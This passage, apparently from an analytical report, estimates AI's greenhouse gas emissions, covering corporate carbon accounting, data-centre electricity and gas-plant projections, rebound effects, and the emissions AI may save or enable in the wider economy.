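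Whether market-based figures are misleading depends on what the company buys. A long-term contract can help a developer pay for a wind farm that would not otherwise exist, which reduces emissions. Technology companies signed about 40% of all such corporate contracts for renewables in 2025, according to the IEA. Certificates from an old wind farm that would have run anyway change very little. S&P Global (2026), a financial data company, reported that Microsoft stopped buying this kind of certificate in 2025. Its market-based emissions then rose tenfold in a year, from 0.26 to 2.7 MtCO2e, while its location-based emissions rose by only 21%. Almost all of the market-based increase came from the change in purchasing, and Microsoft arguably now reports its emissions more honestly.

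The timing of renewable purchases also matters. Google matches 100% of its yearly electricity use with renewable purchases, and its operational emissions fell by 2% in 2025 while its data centres' electricity demand rose by 37%, according to PPC Land. But yearly matching can count solar power generated at noon against electricity that servers use at midnight. According to S&P Global, only 13% of the electricity for Google's data centres in Asia-Pacific is carbon-free on the company's own measure. Google has begun using certificates that match its demand hour by hour, and Trellis, a news site about corporate sustainability, reports that a proposed change to the Greenhouse Gas Protocol would also move towards hourly matching.

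### What companies do not disclose

Amazon's accounts are the hardest to use because they combine its data centres with a vast delivery business. The company emitted 80.8 MtCO2e in 2025, up from 69.5 in 2024, and its sustainability chief blamed data-centre building for the rise, as McDonnell reported in *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says* (2026). According to Trellis, Amazon reports 15.4 MtCO2e of Scope 1 emissions and 3.7 MtCO2e of market-based Scope 2 emissions, but does not publish separate emissions for its cloud division, Amazon Web Services. The IEA had to estimate the division's electricity use from its water use. With that estimate included, Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Microsoft together used 110 TWh in 2024, about a quarter of all data-centre electricity.

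No company that has published a per-query figure has said how its electricity use divides among training, chatbots, agents, video and other uses. These companies' public emissions figures also combine AI with ordinary cloud computing. Outside researchers lack basic facts about the leading models, such as how many tokens each one will produce before its maker retires it. Without that number, nobody can calculate each answer's share of the training emissions. In a worked example in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, training makes up 32% to 56% of a customer's footprint, depending on the number assumed.

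Some secrecy protects real commercial interests, since energy per token reveals how efficient a company's systems are. But companies may benefit from publishing the true figures, which would make their products look better if outside benchmarks overstate energy use by as much as the research suggests.

### AI's share of world emissions

Because of these gaps, AI's total emissions can only be estimated. The IEA expects data-centre emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, which implies roughly 175 million tonnes today, or about 360 grams per kilowatt-hour. If AI-focused centres run on the same mix of power, the 155 TWh they used in 2025 caused about 56 million tonnes of emissions. Guidi and colleagues' figure of 545 grams per kilowatt-hour would give about 84 million tonnes. For Alphabet and Microsoft, emissions from capital goods equal about two-thirds of location-based electricity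 emissions. If the same ratio held for AI as a whole, the higher estimate would rise to about 140 million tonnes.

AI probably caused between 0.1% and 0.25% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2025. Leaving out the hardware and assuming that the whole industry buys as much clean power as Alphabet and Microsoft could lower the estimate to 0.02%, but only if every clean-power certificate is counted as a real cut in emissions.

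*The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) cites an IEA estimate that aviation produces 2.5% of energy-related CO2, or about 950 million tonnes at today's level of fossil emissions. Electricity for AI causes between a seventeenth and an eleventh as much CO2 as aviation, and electricity for all data centres causes a little under a fifth as much. Aviation took decades to reach its present size, whereas electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by half in 2025.

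## How far could AI's own emissions grow?

Many forecasts start from the IEA's. In its central projection, data centres use about 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, roughly twice as much as in 2025 and around 3% of world demand. AI-focused centres use about 465 TWh of that, triple their 2025 use. The IEA expects data-centre emissions to reach around 350 million tonnes a year in 2035. That would be about 2% of the power sector's emissions by then, or 0.6% of today's total human greenhouse gas emissions.

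Other projections of AI's emissions range from under 50 million tonnes a year to, in one worst case, the world's entire carbon budget. They differ mostly because researchers count different things and have different expectations about how long the boom will last and how many announced projects companies will finish.

### How long the boom lasts

In the IEA's central case, electricity use by AI-focused data centres triples in five years. That is growth of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. If their use kept growing by 50% a year, it would reach about 1,200 TWh in 2030 and 8,900 TWh in 2035. The 2035 figure is about 30% of all the electricity the world now generates.

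Growth like that has to level off at some point. A common way to model this is the logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

annual use = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here t is the year, r sets how fast use grows, and m is the year in which use reaches half the ceiling. While use is far below the ceiling, it grows by an almost constant percentage each year. Early data therefore fit a low ceiling about as well as a high one, so forecasters have to choose the ceiling based on their views about demand, money and power supply.

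The IEA uses four scenarios, which *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) summarises. In Headwinds, AI spreads slowly and investment is weak. Lift-Off has faster adoption and more building, and Base lies between them. High Efficiency has as much digital activity as Base but uses less energy for it. The scenarios range from about 750 to 1,750 TWh in 2035, according to a chart in Vanderbauwhede (2026), *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change*. The IEA thinks shortages have made the fastest growth less likely before 2030, but energy-intensive uses of AI could push demand higher afterwards.

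### Counting the buildings

Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, started from individual sites. They gathered public records on 9,946 data centres around the world and looked for signs that a site runs AI, such as liquid cooling or racks that draw unusually large amounts of power. They identified 391 AI-focused sites, including planned ones, and estimated each one's electricity use as

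Data centers' annual electricity use can be estimated by multiplying their power capacity by the 8,760 hours in a year, a discount for projects that may not open, the share of equipment running, its average load, and power usage effectiveness.

They then multiplied the result by the carbon intensity of the local grid, or of the site's own generators if it had them. Under current policies, emissions rise from 20.4 MtCO2e in 2024 to 68.7 in 2030. Electricity use more than quadruples, from 57 to about 250 TWh, while emissions per kilowatt-hour fall by about a quarter. If countries cleaned up their grids fast enough to reach net zero by 2050, the 2030 figure would be 48.3 MtCO2e, still more than twice the 2024 level.

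These totals are probably too low. The IEA's figures imply that AI-focused centres used about 103 TWh in 2024, nearly twice what Xie and colleagues found, and the ratio is about the same for 2030. Their list leaves out sites with no public evidence of AI. Their published range for 2030, 61 to 74 MtCO2e, reflects uncertainty about how much power the listed sites use, but not about which sites belong on the list. At their emissions per kilowatt-hour, the IEA's 465 TWh for 2030 would produce about 128 million tonnes. At today's rough average of 360 grams, it would produce about 167 million.

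Forecasts of AI's emissions can depend more on assumptions about the grid than on assumptions about AI. A study from Oxford's Environmental Change Institute and other institutions forecasts that AI servers in the US will use 220 to 532 TWh in 2030 and cause 24 to 44 million tonnes of CO2. Xie and colleagues expect lower US electricity use, 177 TWh, but higher emissions, 50 million tonnes. They project 0.7 million tonnes for Britain in 2030. According to the Irish Examiner's *Climate impact of AI vastly underestimated amid warning over data centres*, the British government's revised estimate is 34 to 123 million tonnes over 2025 to 2035, an average of at least 3 million a year.

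### Hardware and the worst case

Xie and colleagues leave out embodied emissions, which come from making hardware and constructing buildings, and emissions from producing and transporting gas. Including hardware raises the total a lot, and by a larger proportion as electricity gets cleaner. The insurer Allianz estimates in *Code, carbon, kilowatts* that AI would emit about 329 million tonnes a year even with ambitious decarbonisation, and that hardware and buildings would approach half of the footprint by 2030.

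The yearly figure for hardware depends on how long servers last. In a fleet of constant size,

embodied emissions per year = number of servers × emissions from making one ÷ lifetime in years.

In a hypothetical fleet of a million servers, if making each one emitted 6 tonnes, manufacturing would add 1 million tonnes a year if the servers lasted six years and 2 million if they lasted three. A growing fleet adds more because companies have to buy extra servers as well as replacements. Vanderbauwhede assumes a lifetime of three years and calls this conservative, saying that companies replace AI servers after one and a half to two years.

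A reasonable central range for emissions from AI's electricity and hardware together in 2030 is about 210 to 330 million tonnes. The lower figure assumes 128 million tonnes from electricity and about two-thirds as much from hardware, which is the ratio in Alphabet's and Microsoft's accounts. The higher figure assumes 167 million tonnes from electricity and the same amount from hardware. The range would be 0.4% to 0.6% of present world emissions, up from roughly 0.1% to 0.25% in 2025.

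| Projection | What it covers | Million tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, net-zero grids | Electricity for AI-focused centres | 48 in 2030 |
| Xie and colleagues, current policies | Electricity for AI-focused centres | 69 in 2030 |
| Allianz, ambitious decarbonisation | AI, with hardware | 329 around 2030 |
| IEA, central projection | Electricity for all data centres | 350 in 2035 |
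| Vanderbauwhede, using IEA scenarios | All data centres, with hardware | 350 to 1,250 in 2035 |

Vanderbauwhede presents the last row as emissions from AI data centres, but the IEA scenarios behind it cover data centres of every kind. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) also treats data-centre emissions as AI emissions. It collects estimates for data centres around 2020, which range from 38 to 330 million tonnes depending on what they include, then uses 220 million as the starting figure for AI alone. That is too high for AI in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out.

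Vanderbauwhede's worst case goes much further, with AI data centres using up the entire global CO2 budget. It must come from the study's other set of scenarios, by the consultancy McKinsey & Company, since the IEA scenarios stop far short of it. The article calls this both the budget "for 2040" and the budget "by 2040", which are different quantities. The first would be what the world can emit in that year alone if it is to stay within some temperature limit. If fossil CO2 emissions fell in a straight line from today's 38.2 billion tonnes to zero in 2050, that would be about 16 billion tonnes. The second would be a running total, such as the 130 billion tonnes that remain for an even chance of staying under 1.5°C, or nearly 9 billion a year until 2040. On either reading, AI would have to emit at least seven times the highest figure in the table. The result is better read as a warning about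 where the industry's growth plans would lead than as a forecast, and it depends as much on how small the remaining budget is as on AI's emissions.

### Two figures for the American pipeline

Much of the alarm about future emissions comes from lists of planned projects in the US. Gongloff's figure of 101.5 million tonnes a year comes from a *Financial Times* analysis of 60 of the largest data centres that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta are planning, though Gongloff describes them all as under construction. According to OODA Loop's *Big Tech’s data centre boom poised to drive up carbon emissions*, which reprints the article's opening, the calculation assumes that every site is fully running and that the US generates power as it does now. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, called the figure "a reasonable ballpark estimate".

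Emissions of 101.5 million tonnes correspond to about 274 TWh of electricity at the average US carbon intensity, more than the 224 TWh that all US data centres used in 2025. That is high, but not impossible for the largest projects of the four biggest builders. The emissions estimate would be too high if the grid gets cleaner before these centres open or if the companies fill them slowly. It covers all the work the centres do, not only AI, and leaves out data centres that other companies are building.

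The other figure is much less reliable. Nelder (2026), in *TT#15*, a newsletter on the energy transition, writes that data centres in the US pipeline could add as much as 662 million tonnes a year, or 45% of the emissions of the entire US power industry. Nelder took the number from a Reuters report on *The Power Behind AI* (Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026), published by the Environmental Integrity Project, an American environmental group. The number covers 74 gas plants that would supply data centres directly, so it leaves out every data centre that relies only on the grid. It is also in American short tons, and converts to about 600 million metric tonnes, or 40% of the power industry's emissions.

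The larger problem is that Bird and colleagues added up what the plants could emit at full output all year. That is a normal way to calculate emissions for an air-pollution permit, but a poor way to forecast them. At full output, 143 gigawatts of gas plants would generate about 1,250 TWh a year, more than the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. Plants with no permit application accounted for 386 million of the 662 million tons, and only four plants were under construction at the end of April 2026.

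Day and Chediak (2026), in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, reached 318 million tonnes by assuming that 99 plants, with a total capacity of 126 gigawatts, run at 60% of capacity. Some researchers quoted in Tech Newsday's *AI data centre boom drives surge in U.S. gas-powered infrastructure* expect data-centre plants to run closer to their permitted maximum, since servers need power day and night. But the IEA finds that a site generating its own power from gas needs 30% to 70% more capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. Such a plant can average only 59% to 77% of capacity, so 60% is a sensible, if slightly low, assumption.

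Day and Chediak warn that developers will not build every plant on the list. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) quotes Michael Thomas of the research firm Cleanview, who says that only around 30% of proposed US gas projects have historically opened. He expects 20% to 25% this time, because so many depend on uncertain data-centre projects. The table applies these rates to Day and Chediak's list. It also applies the list's emissions per gigawatt to the IEA's forecast of on-site gas power.

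| Assumption | Gigawatts | Million tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every plant opens and runs at full output (Bird and colleagues) | 143 | 600 |
| Every plant opens and runs at 60% (Day and Chediak) | 126 | 318 |
| 20% to 30% of those plants open | 25–38 | 64–95 |
| The IEA's forecast for 2030 | 15–27 | 38–68 |

By August the research group Global Energy Monitor had counted 189 gigawatts of gas projects for data centres, nearly twice as much as six months earlier. Nelder scales Day and Chediak's estimate up to that capacity and gets 447 million tonnes, though the correct result is 477 million. Martos (2026) reports in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* that only 16.9 gigawatts were under construction and that more than half of the data-centre projects had not named a manufacturer for their turbines or engines. The number of plants built may not double with the proposals,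 because developers sometimes propose the same data centre in several places to see who offers the best deal.

### Why developers are turning to gas

Data centres can't earn money without power, and connecting to the grid can be slow. Xie and colleagues note that new transmission lines in rich countries can take four to eight years to build, while workers can install a gas turbine within weeks once it arrives. Developers have therefore turned to behind-the-meter generation, which means making power on site without using the public grid. In March 2026 only about 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power were running at data centres worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). The IEA's figure of 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030 would be a very large increase, though the agency thinks most data centres would still rather connect to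 the grid.

A data centre that runs on its own gas plant also benefits less as the grid gets cleaner. Texas has built a lot of wind and solar power, and Xie and colleagues expect its grid's emissions per kilowatt-hour to fall by about 42% between 2024 and 2030. With the 2024 grid, AI-focused centres there would emit about 17 million tonnes in 2030. The cleaner grid alone would cut this to 10 million, but on-site gas plants would raise it to 16 million. Germany's Öko-Institut projects that data centres' carbon footprints will improve by 2030 in almost every part of the world but worsen in the US, partly because of dedicated gas plants.

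Data centres that do use the grid are also keeping older plants running. *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares a moderate forecast of US data-centre demand with a faster one. Companies can't add much new capacity before 2030, so existing gas and coal plants supply 55% to 85% of the extra electricity. By 2035 the faster growth leaves US power-sector emissions 6% to 13% higher than they would otherwise be, or roughly 65 to 160 million tonnes a year. Emissions still fall by 6% to 22% from 2024 in every case Rhodium Group modelled, because clean power keeps getting cheaper.

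Utilities' plans point the same way. Three-quarters of the utilities serving the 60 sites in the *Financial Times* analysis are planning or building gas plants, and a third of those with coal plants have delayed closing them, according to Al Bayan's Arabic version of the article (2026). Georgia Power says it needs its coal plants until 2035 or later. Entergy Louisiana is building about 10 gigawatts of gas power, including ten plants for a single Meta data centre, and says that renewables alone can't yet supply a site of that size. It is also adding solar power. Only 17% of the utilities had explicitly told regulators that new gas plants were for data centres, so some of this construction might have happened anyway.

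On 14 September 2026, the EPA repealed the Biden administration's carbon requirements for fossil-fuel power plants and proposed to declare that these plants' emissions do not endanger the public, Gongloff reported in Newsday. The repeal cannot have caused the rush to gas, since the number of planned plants had already soared by then. It matters more for how long new gas plants will run, because their owners no longer have to allow for those requirements when deciding.

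Most of a power plant's cost comes at the start. Once it is built, the owner compares only the cost of fuel and upkeep with the price of power from elsewhere, and may keep running a plant that nobody would choose to build again. A decision made during a few years of scarce electricity can therefore cause emissions for decades. If 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas ran for thirty years at Day and Chediak's rate, they would emit about 1.1 to 2 billion tonnes of CO2 in total, or between one and three weeks of the world's present emissions. The 126 gigawatts on the full list would emit about 9.5 billion tonnes over the same period.

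The gas plants may not run for that long. Xie and colleagues recommend moving sites to the grid as soon as a connection is available and keeping the gas plant as a backup, which would end most of its emissions. Grid power could well be cheaper, because simple gas turbines waste a lot of fuel. But where the grid is short of power, the on-site plant could end up selling electricity to other customers instead of serving only as a backup.

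### What could hold emissions down

Companies are short of much of what they need to build data centres. The IEA expects a shortage of the high-speed memory that AI chips use to last until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and the three leading manufacturers report waits of several years. Money could also run short. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and were on course for about $700 billion in 2026, which is more than the industry can fund itself, so further growth depends on investors continuing to believe that AI will be profitable. Local opposition has led to moratoriums on new data centres in some places. S&P Global reports that announcements of new power plants may already be slowing, partly because demand after 2030 is uncertain.

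Shortages can raise the emissions from each unit of electricity even while they limit the total. Combined-cycle plants, the most efficient gas plants, use waste heat from the turbine to generate more power. They are hard to get, so developers are buying simple turbines and engines instead. According to Bird and colleagues, a simple turbine emits about 50% more per kilowatt-hour than a combined-cycle plant, and an engine about 14% more.

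Contracts for clean power have not kept pace with the industry's growth. Technology companies bought record amounts of clean energy in 2024 and 2025, yet over roughly the first five years of their climate commitments Google's emissions rose by nearly 50%, Amazon's by 33%, Microsoft's by more than 23% and Meta's by more than 60%, according to Fortune (2026). Carbon Brief, drawing mainly on IEA figures, expects data centres' supply of clean power to grow faster than their supply from fossil fuels. Emissions would still rise because fossil generation would also be growing.

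### Efficiency and the rebound effect

The rapid fall in energy per AI task would seem to promise lower emissions, but cheaper tasks also lead people to run more of them. Economists call this the rebound effect and measure it as the share of the expected saving that disappears:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Suppose a service uses 1,000 units of electricity and engineers halve the energy per task. The expected saving is 500 units. If people then run 40% more tasks, the service uses 700 units and saves only 300. The rebound is the share of the expected saving that is lost, in this case 40%. If people run two and a half times as many tasks, the service uses 1,250 units and the rebound is 150%. Economists call a rebound above 100% backfire, because total use rises. If the price falls in line with the energy per task, backfire happens when each 1% cut in price raises the number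 of tasks by more than 1%.

AI's recent history looks like backfire. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity, they must have done roughly fifteen times as much work, measured in tasks of the old kind. Over about the same period, the big AI companies reported three times as many active users, so most of the increase must have come from heavier use per person, from businesses, and from training. Agents, for example, use a lot of energy per job even now. With the previous year's software they would have used far more, so few people would have paid for them.

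This suggests a rebound but does not measure it, because AI also became much more capable that year. People would have used it more even if the price of each answer had not fallen. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know how demand responds to price when quality stays the same.

Backfire does not always happen in computing either. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* cites a finding by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, that busier servers and more efficient equipment had done a lot to restrain data centres' energy use over the previous decade. The IEA's High Efficiency scenario keeps digital activity at the same level as the Base scenario while cutting the energy used, so it in effect assumes no rebound. This makes it closer to a best case than to a prediction of what better chips would do.

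Rebound is likely to be strongest while companies are short of power. If a company has a 100-megawatt grid connection and more customers than it can serve, it will use more efficient software to serve more customers with the same 100 megawatts rather than switch servers off. While demand for AI exceeds supply, the industry's electricity use will depend more on the number of chips and power connections than on the energy needed for each answer.

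## Does AI raise or lower emissions in the rest of the economy?

AI's electricity and hardware may cause 210 to 330 million tonnes of emissions in 2030. One per cent of the world's current greenhouse gas emissions is 584 million tonnes. So if the use of AI raises or lowers emissions in the rest of the economy by even 1%, that change will be larger than AI's own emissions.

AI's effect on emissions in the rest of the economy is also much harder to measure, because nobody can observe what people would have emitted without AI. Researchers have to estimate that figure, called the baseline, and subtract actual emissions from it to calculate the saving. Suppose a delivery company emits 1,000 tonnes of CO2 a year, buys an AI route planner and then emits 900. If an ordinary satnav would have brought emissions down to 930 anyway, AI saved 30 tonnes, not 100. Estimates of increases need a baseline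 too, since an oil company that finds a new field with AI might have found it later without AI.

### What AI could save

The IEA estimates that existing uses of AI could save 13.5 exajoules of energy by 2035, about as much as Indonesia uses in a year and 3% of the energy used by the world's final consumers. Industry accounts for about 8 exajoules of this. The agency scaled up documented cases to whole sectors. For example, the IEA's *AI and climate change* reports that better control of heating and cooling saves around 10% of the energy in buildings with management systems, and that better routes and driving save 5% to 10% in transport.

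In that earlier analysis, from 2025, the IEA estimated the possible saving at 1,400 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035, four times what it then expected data centres to emit. This led to headlines such as Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). But the IEA also wrote that there was "currently no momentum" to ensure that these uses would spread, and that without better conditions their total effect could be marginal.

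Researchers at the London School of Economics and the consultancy Systemiq give a larger estimate in *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025). They estimate that by 2035 AI could cut emissions from power, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles by 3.2 to 5.4 GtCO2e a year. Together, these sectors produce nearly half of the world's emissions.

New products usually spread along the same kind of S-shaped curve that forecasters use for AI's electricity demand. The researchers scored each low-carbon product on its cost compared with the alternatives, its appeal to buyers and how easily people can get it. They used the history of similar technologies to match each combination of scores to a market share. Then they judged how AI would change the scores by 2035 and compared the market shares with and without it. For power and shared cars, they also estimated how much more use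 people would get from the same equipment.

| Sector | Assumed effect of AI by 2035 | Saving (GtCO2e a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Solar and wind plants deliver up to 20% more electricity from the same capacity | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Alternative proteins take 18–33% of the market instead of 8–14%, or 27–50% in the most ambitious case | 0.9–3.0 |
| Light road vehicles | People share more cars, and the adoption rate of electric cars is 25–28 percentage points higher | 0.5–0.6 |

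More than half of the top estimate therefore depends on alternative proteins taking up to half of the meat and dairy market within a decade, which seems very optimistic. The power figure has no range, although it relies on a gain of "up to" 20%. Better forecasting can save at most the solar and wind power that grid operators would otherwise waste. The scores for AI's effect are also judgements, and outsiders can't easily check them because the data are not public.

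Stern and colleagues expect data centres to emit 0.4 to 1.6 GtCO2e in 2035, compared with about 0.35 in the IEA's central projection, and still find that AI's emissions savings are larger. However, they leave out rebound effects and any use of AI that raises emissions, because they wanted to know how large the savings could be. Their result supports their recommendation that governments steer AI towards uses that cut emissions, but it isn't a forecast of AI's net effect.

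### How much of the saving is real so far

Nobody has measured what share of these savings people have achieved. The IEA judges that most successes so far are individual case studies rather than changes across whole systems. In its 2025 industry survey, energy companies most often named a lack of digital skills as the greatest barrier to using AI.

Some of the obstacles are physical. Software often lacks the data it needs because only about 43% of the world's electricity meters and 10% to 15% of its gas meters are smart meters. Other obstacles are financial. Regulators in many places let utilities earn a fixed return on what they spend on equipment, so a utility has a reason to build a new power line even when software could do the same job for less.

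It can also be hard to calculate how many tonnes of emissions AI's successes save. In eight European countries, AI adjusts heating and cooling in 250,000 buildings and can cut demand on the grid by 2 gigawatts when power is short, but much of that demand may only move to another hour. The emissions saved depend on which power plants would have run at each time.

Methane leaks are a better test, because stopping a leak directly affects the climate. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) uses AI to search satellite data for large leaks, then alerts governments and companies. UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) reports that these alerts have contributed to more than 40 repairs or other actions since 2024. AI picked out 80% to 85% of the confirmed leaks before experts reviewed them, and let analysts process 12 to 15 times as much data. UNEP compares the benefit to removing a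 year's emissions from almost 24 million petrol cars. Gongloff used about the same number of cars to describe the yearly emissions of 60 planned data centres.

The two figures are less alike than they look. UNEP seems to have multiplied the 1.2 million tonnes of methane that the leaking sites had emitted by about 80, which is methane's warming effect relative to CO2 over 20 years. Over a century the multiplier is only about 30, which would reduce the benefit from about 96 MtCO2e to 36. More importantly, the saving is the methane that the sites would have gone on to emit, not what had already escaped. That could be more than 1.2 million tonnes if the leaks would have lasted for years, or less if the companies would soon have fixed them anyway. The alerts probably prevented a lot of warming, but the published figure doesn't show how much.

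### Enabled emissions from oil and gas

Enabled emissions are emissions elsewhere in the economy that AI makes possible, for example by helping oil and gas companies produce more. According to Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*, Boston Consulting Group says AI can cut the processing time for a three-dimensional seismic survey from a year to about two weeks. Wood Mackenzie estimates that AI tools could give the industry access to an extra 470 billion barrels from existing fields. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) cites an industry analysis in which AI and other digital tools cut production costs by 10% to 20%. One expert interviewed for *Expert Assessment* (2025) said that India's Oil and Natural Gas Corporation drilled at three sites picked out by AI, and that all three wells produced.

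Burning 470 billion barrels would emit roughly 200 billion tonnes of CO2, more than five years of the world's fossil emissions. But not every barrel that AI unlocks is an extra barrel burned. More supply lowers the price, and a lower price makes people burn more oil but also makes other producers pump less. For a small change, the share of new supply that adds to consumption is roughly

extra share = demand response ÷ (demand response + supply response)

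where each response is the percentage change in oil bought or produced when the price changes by 1%. If buyers respond by 0.2% and other producers by 0.6%, then 25 of every 100 new barrels add to consumption and the other 75 replace oil that someone else would have sold. These values are invented, but they show why one can't just multiply barrels by emissions per barrel. *Counting own goals* (2026) includes a calculation of that kind, which gives 7.8 to 16.6 GtCO2e a year, and calls the result unrealistic or even absurd.

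In a 2026 paper in *npj Climate Action*, Will Alpine, Holly Alpine, Nathan Geldner and Maksym Chepeliev dealt with this problem by using a model of the world economy. The Alpines are former Microsoft employees who now run the Enabled Emissions Campaign, Geldner is an independent researcher, and Chepeliev works at Purdue University. According to Inside Climate News, they collected data and forecasts of how much AI helps fossil fuel and renewable energy companies, and converted these into productivity gains for each industry. They then ran the model with levels of AI adoption from none to heavy use, and adjusted it to match the IEA's projections for 2035.

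In scenarios where AI helped both fossil fuel and renewable energy companies, emissions rose by a net 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, according to Public Citizen's *New Peer-Reviewed Study Finds that AI Boosts Fossil Fuels More than Renewables*. That is 1.2% to 4.8% of the world's energy-related emissions in 2024, and 1.3 to 5 times what the IEA expects all data centres to emit in 2035. Across the 64 scenarios, emissions fell only when AI gave fossil fuel companies no productivity gain, Holly Alpine told Axios (*AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions*, 2026). To keep emissions level, AI would have to help renewables four to five times as much as it helps oil and gas.

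One likely reason for the imbalance is that cheaper oil leads directly to more burning, whereas cheaper renewable power replaces only some fossil fuel. Some of that power meets new demand created by the lower price, and it does little to reduce the petrol that cars burn.

TechRepublic's *Could AI Increase Fossil Fuel Emissions in APAC Oil and Gas?* (2026) points out that these numbers are results from a model, not measurements. The article describes how the oil and gas companies PETRONAS and Woodside use AI, and notes that neither case shows that AI has raised emissions. *Counting own goals* also says that its examples can't establish a general causal link. Some of the productivity gains would have come without modern AI, because oil companies were using advanced computing long before the current boom. One of the first uses of CUDA, the Nvidia software that lets graphics chips do general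 calculations, was processing geological surveys.

The American Petroleum Institute, which represents the US oil and gas industry, told Axios that companies are producing more energy while reducing emissions through better technology. This could be true of wells and refineries, where AI can find leaks and save fuel. But most of the emissions from a barrel of oil come from burning it, so cleaner production doesn't cancel the effect of selling more. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, says AI will maximise output if that is the only goal an operator sets, but it can also serve environmental goals if the operator includes them.

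The direction of the effect is therefore plausible, but its size is very uncertain. Even at the low estimate, enabled emissions would be a bigger climate problem than data centres. The IEA's comparison of savings with data-centre emissions leaves them out, which is a serious gap.

### Emissions from faster growth

The IEA estimated how much extra energy AI-driven growth would use. It started with forecasts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which AI makes the world economy 1.3% to 3.8% larger in 2035 than it would otherwise be. When it added this extra output to its energy models for each major economy, world energy demand rose by 0.9% to 2.6%, or 6 to 19 exajoules. The IEA's summary of the same report gives the rise as 1% to 4%, which looks more like the range for economic output.

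Energy demand rises only about two-thirds as much as output because AI adds most to services such as finance and software, and to rich countries, where energy use rises less with income. In these countries, energy use per person has fallen by 15% since the mid-2000s, while output per person has grown by a quarter. If emissions rose in line with energy demand, growth from AI would add roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tonnes of CO2 a year at today's level of fossil emissions. Cleaner energy would reduce this increase.

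The IEA argues that energy policy and technology matter much more than this growth effect. That is persuasive for growth of a few per cent, since a country can easily cut more emissions by replacing coal plants than such growth would add. MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) calls growth a bigger climate threat than data centres, but it reports on a case in which AI eventually makes the world economy 25% larger, with no new climate policy. In both analyses, policy would decide the outcome. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* also finds that AI raises emissions, partly through growth, if climate policy does not become stricter.

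Economists disagree widely about how much AI will increase growth. The IEA cites one estimate that AI will add only 0.9% to 1.6% to output over ten years, and a scenario in which artificial general intelligence makes the economy grow by 18% a year. We could infer very little about that second scenario from past links between income and energy use. People might use far more energy, or they might replace fossil fuels much faster than anyone now expects.

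The estimates of 13.5 exajoules of possible savings and 6 to 19 exajoules of extra demand measure different things, so subtracting one from the other would not give the net effect. The savings are in final energy, the energy that reaches users. The extra demand estimates imply a world total of around 700 exajoules, far above the roughly 450 exajoules of final energy, so they must include energy lost in power stations and elsewhere. The IEA also warns against combining its estimates into one net figure, because some are much less certain than others.

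### Will AI pay back its own emissions?

AI companies and their supporters often say that AI will prevent more emissions than it causes. One widely repeated claim is that it could cut world emissions by up to 10%. Stern and colleagues trace estimates of 5% to 10% by 2030 to a report by Google and Boston Consulting Group. They note that such studies are not peer-reviewed, don't disclose all their methods and come from companies that sell AI. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) objects that a proper estimate needs a baseline, a systematic assessment of consequences and an allowance for rebound.

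The energy analyst Ketan Joshi reviewed 154 claims that AI benefits the climate. Only 26% cited published academic papers and 36% cited no evidence, according to Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026). It and other environmental groups commissioned the review, so they had a view already, but anyone can check whether a claim has a citation. The review also found no case in which consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT had led to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions, as reported in CAAD's *36% of claims that AI benefits the climate did not cite any evidence at all*. A claim without evidence could still be true, though, so the better test is to ask how much of the potential people would have to achieve. One can write this as

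realised saving = potential saving × share achieved × (1 − rebound)

The IEA estimates that AI could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, and it expects data centres to emit about 350 million. With no rebound, AI would break even if users achieved 25% of the potential saving. If rebound cancelled 40% of each saving, they would need to achieve about 42%. *The Energy and AI Nexus*, an IEA presentation (Singh, 2026), gives data-centre emissions of 500 million tonnes in the agency's fastest-growth scenario, which raises the two figures to 36% and 60%. These targets are possible but demanding, given how few uses have spread beyond case studies.

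Adding enabled emissions makes the test much harder to pass. With the Alpines' low estimate of 470 million tonnes, users would need to achieve 59% of the potential savings in the central case, even with no rebound. With the high estimate, the savings could not cover the emissions even if everyone adopted every tool. The check is rough because the estimates come from different models, and it leaves out growth and possible savings in food and power. But it shows that the claim is fairly safe only if one ignores how AI raises other people's emissions.

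The AI software that runs a building's heating or forecasts wind power is usually small and specialised. The IEA says its energy footprint is typically many orders of magnitude lower than that of the large general models that drive data-centre growth. UNEP's methane detectors are also small. If a society could get most of the savings from AI without giant data centres, those savings don't justify building them. The two kinds of AI aren't entirely separate, because methods developed for chatbots and image generators have improved scientific models, and some researchers now use large language models in energy work. Still, anyone who cites efficient heating to defend a new data centre needs to explain how the data centre helps to produce it.

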